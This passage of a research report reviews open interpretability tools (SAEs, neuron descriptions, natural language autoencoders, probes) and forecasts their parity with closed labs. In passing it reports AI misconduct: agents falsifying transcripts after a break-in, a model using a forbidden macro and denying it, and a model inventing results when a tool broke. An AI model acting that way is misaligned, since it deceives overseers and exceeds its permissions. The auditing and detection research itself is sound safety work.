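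Chen then simulated 49 GPT-2 features on new text without these clues. Predictions from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations, compared with 0.01 for shuffled descriptions. The descriptions therefore contain information, but someone who knew only a feature's description would predict its activations badly.

Some features may not have a topic to name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights rather than example texts to calculate which output tokens each feature makes more likely. For only about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models, those tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The share depends on the thresholds they chose. Other features may, for example, direct the model's attention, which a summary of example texts could easily miss.

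### Reading the model's own neurons

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that the dictionary might be unnecessary. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number per token. The MLP multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers had mostly given up on trying to interpret individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

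In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations are separate poles. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and older tools. Cammarata reports similar results to Qwen3-32B's for models as large as Kimi K3, but warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

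Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues first set the weakest neuron activations in its experts to zero. Removing 92.2 per cent of the activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

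Next, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge was 95 per cent accurate at telling random text from passages where the neuron fired. For strong activations, replacing the neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

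The 95 per cent figure has the same weakness as the French example, because random text is an easy comparison. The simulation result is better evidence, although it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on unrelated inputs about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" in both cases. An existing automatic description of the neuron doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases.

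This may partly explain an older, contrary result. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons scored significantly worse than descriptions of SAE features, but they based the neuron descriptions on the texts that activated each neuron.

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weights models. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

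### Objections to the neuron results

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the forum user inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model and leaves out that model's "shared expert", which processes every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. A more efficient choice of neurons reduces this to 12 per cent.

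Inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. That averages about 4,600 per layer across the largest model's 62 layers, too many for anyone to read a description of each one for every token. By comparison, the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied use fewer than 60 features at a time.

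Explaining a single output requires far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. This is compatible with inneratom-ai's result, because a circuit includes only the neurons that matter for one output, while inneratom-ai counted the neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions in general.

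Another forum user, testingthewaters (2026), argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the conclusions depend on which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour, so testingthewaters wants to see results on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The objection applies equally to SAEs, and to Anthropic's work unless its samples included such texts. It is a good reason not to expect an investigator to get 95 per cent accuracy on an unusual transcript.

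### Which costs neurons remove

If neurons are good enough units of analysis, outsiders don't have to train a dictionary, store terabytes of activations or worry about unexplained variance. But they may have more units to name. Kimi K2's experts contain about 47 million neurons, compared with 7 million features in a set of SAEs covering every layer.

| For all of Kimi K2 | SAEs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
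| Training | $2,600 to $210,000 | None |
| Units to describe | 7 million | 47 million |
| Descriptions and a cheap check | $7,000 | $47,000 |
| Strict check | $1.4 million | $9.7 million |

Describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately would double the neuron figures, and agents that experiment on every neuron would probably cost more still. Using neurons therefore doesn't clearly reduce the total cost. Their main advantage is that they are available the day a model is released, and researchers can wait to describe a neuron until it appears in a circuit they care about.

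The model also still has to be run, and on more text than before. Each K2 expert processes only about one token in 48, so 10 million tokens per expert requires 480 million in total. At the speed Goodfire reached on K2 Thinking, that would take about 76 GPU-hours, or $230.

Large-scale naming is already practical on small models. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all 884,736 replies, but no human has checked the labels.

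Progress of this kind would not count toward the coverage-parity question, which requires SAEs and transcoders. Even if open researchers traced circuits through Kimi K3's neurons, the question would still resolve No. A version for later years should accept attribution graphs built from neurons.

### Reusing a describer

Another way to reduce the labelling needed is to train one model to describe features from many dictionaries. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to write the description. The training data are Neuronpedia descriptions that passed a quality filter. Once trained, the model can describe a new feature without example texts.

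The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia on 56 per cent of 1,000 well-described features at layer 16. Agreement fell to about a quarter at layer 53, and the 1-billion-parameter version never exceeded 17 per cent on the same kind of test. These figures don't measure accuracy, since the Neuronpedia descriptions could be wrong.

Meng and colleagues described another model's features by fitting a linear map between the two models on ordinary text. The models shared a tokeniser, so their tokens lined up exactly. Kimi K3 and Gemma split text differently, which would make the map harder to fit.

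*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes activations instead of features and works across model families. A small adapter translates each activation into inputs the describer can use. A describer trained on Llama activations, with only a new adapter fitted for Qwen3 4B, did about as well as one trained fully for Qwen3 4B (0.347 against 0.344 on a measure of similarity in meaning).

The largest model whose activations the describer was used on had 34 billion parameters. The describer's training set has about 1.4 million examples of at most 64 tokens each, or up to 91 million tokens in total. Collecting the activations from Kimi K3 would take under 50 GPU-hours at the speeds assumed earlier, so an adapter is affordable if the method works on a model of K3's size. But the tests mostly cover what the input text was about, such as a person's profession, so doing well on them doesn't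 show that the describer can report what a model intends.

### Examples for probes

Outsiders have little trouble getting labelled data for a topic such as medicine or cybercrime. They can check each label by reading the text, and Kim and colleagues' probes needed only 100 examples of each kind. A language model can write or sort that many at negligible cost, and outsiders can run the same texts through every new model.

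Shared labels could reduce the work further. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a project called GAVEL replaces broad labels such as "cybercrime" with small elements such as "create content" and "personal information". Logical rules combine these elements to detect a threat such as phishing. GAVEL's developers want an open collection of elements and rules, like the malware detection rules that security teams already share. Each element would still need a detector fitted to each model, but a new threat might need only a new rule.

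### Why deception is harder to label

A false statement can be a lie or a mistake, and the text may be identical in both cases. To label it as deception, someone has to know that the model represented the statement as false and made it to mislead. Getting one label took a lot of work in the rigged-calculator case, which looked like deception until Anthropic's researchers investigated it with an NLA and an attribution graph.

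Telling a model to lie produces thousands of examples quickly, but every lie comes with an instruction to lie, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead. Labelling examples with an NLA avoids this problem but passes the NLA's errors to the probe.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is similarly hard to label. Researchers can write sentences saying that a situation is a test or is real, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those labels describe the sentence rather than what the model believes. Transcripts in which a model voices suspicion provide better labels, though only for suspicion that is already visible in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken suspicion without any labels, but then had to support the finding with other methods.

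Real examples are also rare. Suppose a model deceives users in one conversation out of 10,000. Finding 100 cases means searching a million conversations, and a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would also flag about 10,000 conversations with no deception. A closed lab has the conversations and the money to pay people to check the flagged ones, but an independent researcher usually has neither.

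This shortage won't necessarily delay coverage parity. The question requires a deception probe but sets no standard for it, so a probe trained on staged lies would count. The shortage is more likely to delay result parity, because auditors have to find behaviour that nobody has described to them.

### Known answers and incident records

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that probes, SAEs and other common methods can produce plausible but meaningless explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares the field to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

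Anyone can easily run a tool on a random network, or swap the descriptions of two features as Chen did, and see whether the results get worse. These controls can show that a tool is useless, but they can't confirm that a particular explanation is right. Confirming an explanation requires a case with a known cause, which researchers can create by planting a behaviour in a model or find by investigating a real incident.

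Closed labs have an advantage in studying real incidents. Anthropic needed its training data to confirm why Claude answered in the wrong language. OpenAI has transcripts from the July 2026 break-in, some of which the agents falsified. If METR's rate of roughly 7 per cent holds for all the transcripts, about 90 are falsified, nearly as many positive examples as Kim and colleagues used for each probe. A probe trained on the falsified transcripts might learn features specific to that one incident. They would be more useful for testing a probe trained on other data, provided OpenAI can still run the models involved.

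Publishing the transcripts would only partly help outsiders. They could run the text through an open-weights model, but the activations would show how that model represents another model's cover-up. To study the open-weights model's own deception, they would need records of incidents involving that model.

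## Checking whether the open tools are usable

An SAE that anyone can download counts towards coverage parity whether or not it is useful. Testing whether it is useful requires comparing it with simpler methods on a real task. SAEs have done worse than simpler methods in several of these comparisons. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words, look more promising, and have recovered secret words from open models with up to 70 billion parameters. But the tests on open models differ so much from Anthropic's audits of Claude that the result gap is still unknown.

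### What a fair test needs

Suppose a company wants to block harmful prompts, and a researcher builds a detector from SAE features. It catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones. If a linear probe trained on the same examples catches 95 with the same number of false alarms, the company has no reason to use the SAE.

This is a fair test because the company needs the job done, people know which prompts are harmful, and both detectors had the same information. For auditing tools, the baseline is an investigator who can only talk to the model. Researchers can also replace the learned parts of a tool with random numbers. If the tool's score barely changes, it is poor evidence that the tool has learned anything.

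### SAEs against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with about ten other ways to detect a concept in text or make a model talk about it. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope's features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The other methods could learn each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. The detection test included hard cases in which a related word had a different meaning.

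In the steering test, each method had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. So a method can't score well by leaving the model unchanged, or by making it repeat "baseball" until the answer is unreadable.

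In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the simple difference between two average activations, at both steering and detection. SAEs need no labelled examples, but that saves little here, because AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. Not needing them would matter more for deception, where good examples are scarce.

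In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a task closer to safety work: detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute, and this was one reason the team cut back its basic research on SAEs. The result is more worrying than AxBench for anyone hoping to use SAEs as monitors, because companies need to detect harmful requests, including unfamiliar ones.

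### Scores that a nearly random dictionary can match

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE by training them on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in a real model. Each SAE's dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were features.

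All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent and the other three found almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. The type of SAE may also matter for the open tools, since Qwen-Scope uses TopK while Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, one of the three that did badly.

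Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside restricted versions. In one restricted version, each feature started with a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions held near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
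| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test checks, for example, whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.

These results are less damaging than they look because the restriction is looser than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started out unrelated to a concept can end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it, so the restricted SAE could still learn a good deal. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the fact-changing score to about 0.6.

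In concept detection, however, SAEs with random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as ordinary SAEs. Guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match any broad concept by chance. They present their work as a criticism of the usual tests and don't conclude that SAEs are useless.

The same criticism applies to the coverage-parity question. It accepts SAEs that explain at least 80 per cent of the variance, and the nearly random dictionary explained 79 per cent. A stricter version could require each SAE to clearly beat a frozen copy, trained on the same text, at some useful task.

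### Better labels and a different job

Defenders of SAEs have two main replies. The first is that AxBench used bad labels. Its concepts came from automatic descriptions of the text that activates each feature, which may not match what the feature makes the model write. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", they called it a baseball feature and used it to steer Gemma 2 9B.

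On several sites, SAE features did about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench. Prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their topics were also easier, and prompting scored higher than it had in AxBench too. But SAEs scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, so bad labels probably explain part of their poor result in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen still call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model, and recommend it for research rather than for products.

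Peng, Movva and colleagues give the other reply in *Position*. They accept that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the evidence, since AxBench and the harmful-intent test both specified the concept in advance. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden behaviour has no examples to train a probe on.

Discovery still requires someone to interpret the feature, which is easy to get wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected the features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature for the word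 "wait" could be mistaken for a reasoning feature because models often write "wait" while reasoning.

For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and others paraphrased reasoning but didn't activate it. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, and the model being studied might represent reasoning across many features rather than in one. Even so, an auditor who finds a feature called "planning to deceive" should look for similar counterexamples before trusting the label.

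### What Alibaba did with its SAEs

*Qwen-Scope* has the most practical examples of open SAEs in use, mostly on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. It gives only two examples of steering. In one, a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and suppressing a feature for Chinese fixed the answer. In the other, strengthening a feature made the model continue a modern story in classical Chinese style. These examples show that steering can work, but not how often it works or whether a clear instruction would have done the same.

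The toxicity detector finds features that are active more often in toxic text than in clean text, and flags any text in which one of them is active. Alibaba's team chose the features using 4,000 texts per language and tested them on another 1,000. In English, the best version had an F1 score above 0.90. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) With a tenth of the examples, the detector kept 99 per cent of its performance. Features chosen in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Amharic.

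Judging whether this detector is worth using requires comparing its score with that of a linear probe trained on the same texts. The detector's main attraction is that a person can trace each flag to a particular feature and token.

The training experiments are better evidence because they do include other methods. The team fine-tuned models with an added penalty whenever the feature for an unwanted language became too active:

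| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best method without SAEs | Fine-tuning with the SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The percentages are the share of answers that contained the unwanted language. The SAE penalty reduced that share the most in all three cases, though its lead was small for Chinese on the larger model, where it cut the rate by 31 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best other method. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 but went further and found faulty training examples that probably caused it.

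The team also used SAEs to write safety training data. They found safety-related features that the existing examples didn't activate, and had GPT-4 write prompts to activate them. Qwen3 8B then handled 77.75 per cent of test requests correctly, compared with 72 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary synthetic data. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5 per cent instead of 36), while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20 to 24 per cent. A company that worries more about dangerous answers than about needless refusals might prefer the ordinary data.

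### Using an NLA on a fine-tuned copy

Auditors often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model rather than the original its NLA was trained for. If every copy needed its own NLA, few outsiders could afford to check them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the four open NLAs that Anthropic released in May 2026 on fine-tuned copies. Most of these copies were model organisms that played Taboo, 20 for each original model, each with a different secret word.

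The NLAs mostly kept working. For Qwen2.5 7B and the two Gemma 3 models, the average change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was between −0.05 and +0.10. For Llama 3.3 70B, FVE fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and 0.31 on prompts about the game, but it had started higher, so the reconstructions were still about as good as those for the original Qwen model. The Qwen NLA was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily retrained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens.

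A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, so other researchers checked whether the NLAs could reveal the secret words. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs on 12 Taboo organisms, three for each of the four models. Without further training of the NLAs, the explanations named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

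They also reduced the number of explanations to read by having a simple program choose token positions based on the layout of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. On three of four datasets, reading 5 per cent of positions kept at least 95.8 per cent of the success rate from reading all of them. Success meant that at least one explanation was about the secret or attack in question. On the fourth dataset, which contains lies and honest answers, the figure was 81 per cent. Half of the transcripts in each dataset were no longer than a few hundred tokens, so these results might not carry over to an AI agent's long work logs.

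### Whether the describer is only rewriting the text

Like an activation oracle, an NLA might only reconstruct the nearby text and describe that, which would tell an auditor nothing new.

Torrielli and colleagues tested this objection by giving organisms with different secret words the same prompts, none of which contained any of those words. At the positions where the text was identical, the explanations named the right word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another organism's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Rewriting identical text couldn't produce these differences, so the NLA must have used something in the activations.

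Blasi Núñez and colleagues have even stronger evidence. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's activation at the same token, then had the NLA describe the difference. This worked best on tokens before the user's message. The text there was only a standard opening such as "You are a helpful assistant", but the explanations still revealed the secret for most organisms. However, the NLA mentioned the word "book" for nearly every organism, so that word was little evidence of a particular secret.

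These tests show that an NLA can go beyond the text, but it may still sometimes just rewrite it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured how much of the text's wording an NLA copies. The longest run copied by the standard NLA for Qwen3 8B averaged 2.8 tokens, compared with 11.2 for a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the copying version. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that an NLA reports a model's hidden thoughts, because a reconstructor can reach most of that FVE from the text alone.

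### Harder questions for an NLA

Bazzani and Mossing, who worked together through Anthropic's fellows programme, also built tests that resemble parts of an audit. In one, Qwen3 8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself. The explanations contained information that Qwen couldn't give when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor who can use a stronger model may not need the NLA for this.

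Another test is closer to the case in which Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and denied it. The researchers gave 62 office tasks to Qwen that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations at the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1 per cent. The success rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare versions of the NLA.

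The least encouraging results came from a test of whether the NLA's explanations could show why Qwen had given a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. A judge read the NLA's explanation and estimated whether the misleading mark had caused Qwen's mistake. The researchers could check the judge's estimate by removing the mark and asking Qwen again. Scores stopped improving early in training, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help much.

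Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study in which NLAs and other activation tools were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Auditors often want to know this, and for now running the edited prompt is a better way to find out.

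Longer training didn't always help either. Every score rose during the first 100 steps, but some later fell even as the reconstructions kept improving. For example, explanations of arithmetic and algebra problems became less likely to mention a plausible method. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage made the explanations more accurate, but doing so throughout training mainly made the explanations vaguer.

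### Audits with and without internal tools

The secret-word tests don't show how much an NLA adds to an ordinary investigation. If a model keeps hinting at "snow", anyone who plays the game with it might guess the word from the hints alone. Measuring the NLA's benefit requires running the same audit without access to the model's internals.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with three versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Each had been fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice, which can make a model misbehave much more widely. An AI agent read the output of one tool and tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done. Another agent had no interpretability tools but could send up to five prompts to the original and modified models. Each audit was graded from 1 to 5, and the table shows averages over five attempts.

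| What the agent could use | Risky financial advice | Bad medical advice | Extreme sports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Five prompts, no internal tools | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

Every internal tool beat the five prompts on every model. The Activation Difference Lens did best on average and requires no training. It takes the difference between the two models' activations, finds the words that the difference points towards, and uses the difference to steer the model. NLAs did less well because their explanations usually began with the type of text, such as "blog-style article", and the agent gave that more weight than the passing mentions of bad advice.

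Five prompts are a weak baseline, since an investigator who could ask hundreds of questions about money, health and sport might well have noticed the problem. All three tools also rely on comparing the modified model with its original. This works for a fine-tuned copy of a public model, but it may be impossible for a new model if its developer releases only the final version.

### How far this compares with Claude

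In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of audits. This isn't comparable with the 14 to 27 per cent for secret words, because those figures are percentages of token positions, not audits. An auditor who reads explanations at 20 positions has 20 chances to see the word.

The Qwen audits are a better match, since they also used AI agents with and without an NLA. In both experiments the NLA helped. The size of the benefit isn't comparable, for several reasons:

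| | Anthropic's audit | Open audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
| What the auditor had to find | A hidden motive | The subject and effect of fine-tuning |
| NLA trained for | The modified model | The original model |
| Could the agent also question the model? | Yes | Not when it used the NLA |
| Result without and with the NLA | Under 3%; 12–15% | Grades of 1.80 and 2.67 out of 5 |

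Some of these differences made the open audit easier and others made it harder, so nobody can convert one result into the other. The open audit was also much too small for the result-parity question, which requires 100 attempts, ten behaviours and a model with a trillion parameters. It had 15 attempts per tool, three behaviours and a model with about 7 billion parameters.

For a fair comparison, researchers would plant the same behaviours in a closed and an open model, then give the same agent the same tools and time to find them in each. Outsiders could start with the open model, using Llama 3.3 70B, which already has an SAE, an NLA and a Jacobian lens. They could measure how often the agent finds the planted behaviours with and without those tools, and a closed lab could compare the results with its own.

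| Task | What open tools do now | Largest model tested | Against a simpler method | Result gap with closed labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a topic | SAE features and steering vectors work | Gemma 2 9B | Prompting works better | Probably small, since Anthropic also uses simple steering |
| Detecting toxic text | SAE features reach an F1 above 0.90 in English | Qwen3 8B | No matching probe score; probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent | Unknown |
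| Reducing unwanted language switching | An SAE penalty helps during fine-tuning | Qwen3 8B | Usually better than other training methods | Unknown |
| Revealing a secret word | NLAs name it at 14–27% of positions | Llama 3.3 70B | No matching audit without tools | Unknown |
| Noticing an invented result | NLAs sometimes do, at an unstable rate | Qwen3 8B | No matching audit without tools | Unknown |
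| Predicting the effect of a changed prompt | NLAs add little or nothing | Qwen3 8B, on a related task | Running the changed prompt is better | Unknown |
| Identifying harmful fine-tuning | Grades of 2.67 to 3.55 out of 5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Better than five prompts, which scored 1.80 | Unknown, because the scoring differs |

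## Turning the evidence into dated probabilities

Open tools will probably keep up with the labs' published methods on small models, but before 2030 the strongest open-weights model is unlikely to get a full set of tools within six months of its release. For the end of 2028, the probabilities worked out below are about 70 per cent for method parity, 8 per cent for coverage parity and 9 per cent for result parity. The inputs are labelled as measured or judged so that readers can replace any judged number they disagree with.

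The original resolution texts have different deadlines, so these forecasts use versions that all resolve at the end of a year. For 2028, method parity covers tools that the labs publish in the twelve months to June, coverage parity concerns the strongest open-weights model of mid-2028, and result parity keeps its deadline of 31 December. The 2027 version moves every date one year earlier, and the 2030 version moves every date two years later. Each year is a separate question, so a Yes for 2027 would not settle 2028.

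### A formula for the lag

A log-normal distribution suits waiting times because it treats errors as multiples. If the median is six months, a lag of more than twelve is exactly as likely as a lag of less than three. The chance that a tool arrives within t months is

P(lag ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t / m) / s)

Here m is the median, s is the spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its centre. If the 90th percentile is q, then s = ln(q / m) / 1.28, because 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre.

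Suppose that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, a forecaster judged that a full public set of tools would take a median of six months, with a 90th percentile of 18. Under a lognormal distribution, the spread is ln(3) / 1.28 = 0.86, and the chance of a full set within 12 months is Φ(0.69 / 0.86), or 79 per cent.

By 5 December 2026, K3 had been out for 131 days, or 4.3 months, with no public SAE, transcoder or NLA that a search could find. None of the post titles in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, its blog, mentions one up to 9 November. The forecaster therefore has to drop the part of the distribution that has already passed:

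P(lag ≤ 12, given lag > 4.3) = (0.79 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.68

Four months without a set lower the forecast only from 79 to 68 per cent, because a median of six months did not imply a set by December. The choice of median affects the forecast much more. The table keeps the spread at 0.86 and changes only the median. Its last column gives the chance, under each median, that none of five large models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) would have SAEs or transcoders for every layer by now.

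| Median in months (judged) | Set for K3 within 12 months, seen from its release | The same, given none after 4.3 months | Chance that all five models are still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 84% | Under 0.001% |
| 6 | 79% | 68% | 0.05% |
| 12 | 50% | 43% | 2% |
| 24 | 21% | 19% | 23% |
| 48 | 5% | 5% | 65% |

If the median were six months, the record of these five models would have had a 1-in-2,000 chance of occurring. Six months is a reasonable guess for a model the size of Gemma 3 but far too short for K3.

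### Weighing the record of large models

The longest median in the table fits the record best, and an even longer one would fit better. But five unfinished waits can only show that the median probably isn't short, not where it is, so a forecaster also needs the wider base rates. A full-sized copy of GPT-2 took 6 months and a model equal to GPT-3 took 23. Given those times, a forecaster who hadn't yet looked at the five models might give the medians of 6, 12, 24 and 48 months weights of 30, 35, 25 and 10 per cent. These weights are a matter of judgement.

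Bayes' rule updates each weight by multiplying it by the chance of the observed record under its median, then rescaling so that the weights add up to 100 per cent. The new weights are 0.1, 7, 44 and 49 per cent. Averaging the table's third column with these weights gives a 14 per cent chance that K3 will have SAEs or transcoders for every layer by 27 July 2027.

The same lack of funding or interest could explain all five waits, so they are not independent evidence. Giving the record half weight, by taking the square root of each probability in the last column, raises the 14 per cent to 21. But the five leave out Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model, which have no known set either, and including them would lower the estimate. Keeping 14 per cent therefore seems better.

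A full set also needs an NLA, described features and probes. If K3 had dictionaries for every layer, the chance of the rest following in time would be about 50 per cent. That figure is a judgement, and it lowers the forecast for a full set for K3 to 7 per cent. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for a full set by 27 January 2027, when K3 will be six months old.

The spread is uncertain too. The measured lags to a model's first tool have a spread of 1.3, or 0.7 excluding gpt-oss-20b's lag of three days. With a median of 24 months, a spread of 1.3 would raise the chance of a full set of tools within six months of release from 5 to 14 per cent.

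### Jacobian lenses arrive much sooner

Kimi K3 has one interpretability tool, a Jacobian lens. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, fitted it using 14 short passages, which took about 592 GPU-hours on Nvidia B300 chips. The post describing the work doesn't mention a download, so the lens may not be public.

In its clearest test, Fireworks AI told K3 to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on a sum, then again while concentrating on citrus fruit. K3 wrote the same sentence both times, but the lens showed number words at 9 of 10 token positions in the first run and citrus words at 8 of 10 in the second, with no overlap. The broader results are weaker evidence. All 20 lists of expected words had a match, but the company had chosen the lists from K3's readouts and counted a list as matched if any of its words appeared in the top ten at any sampled position. The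 Qwen3.5-9B result is more convincing, since 19 of the same 20 lists matched on that model too.

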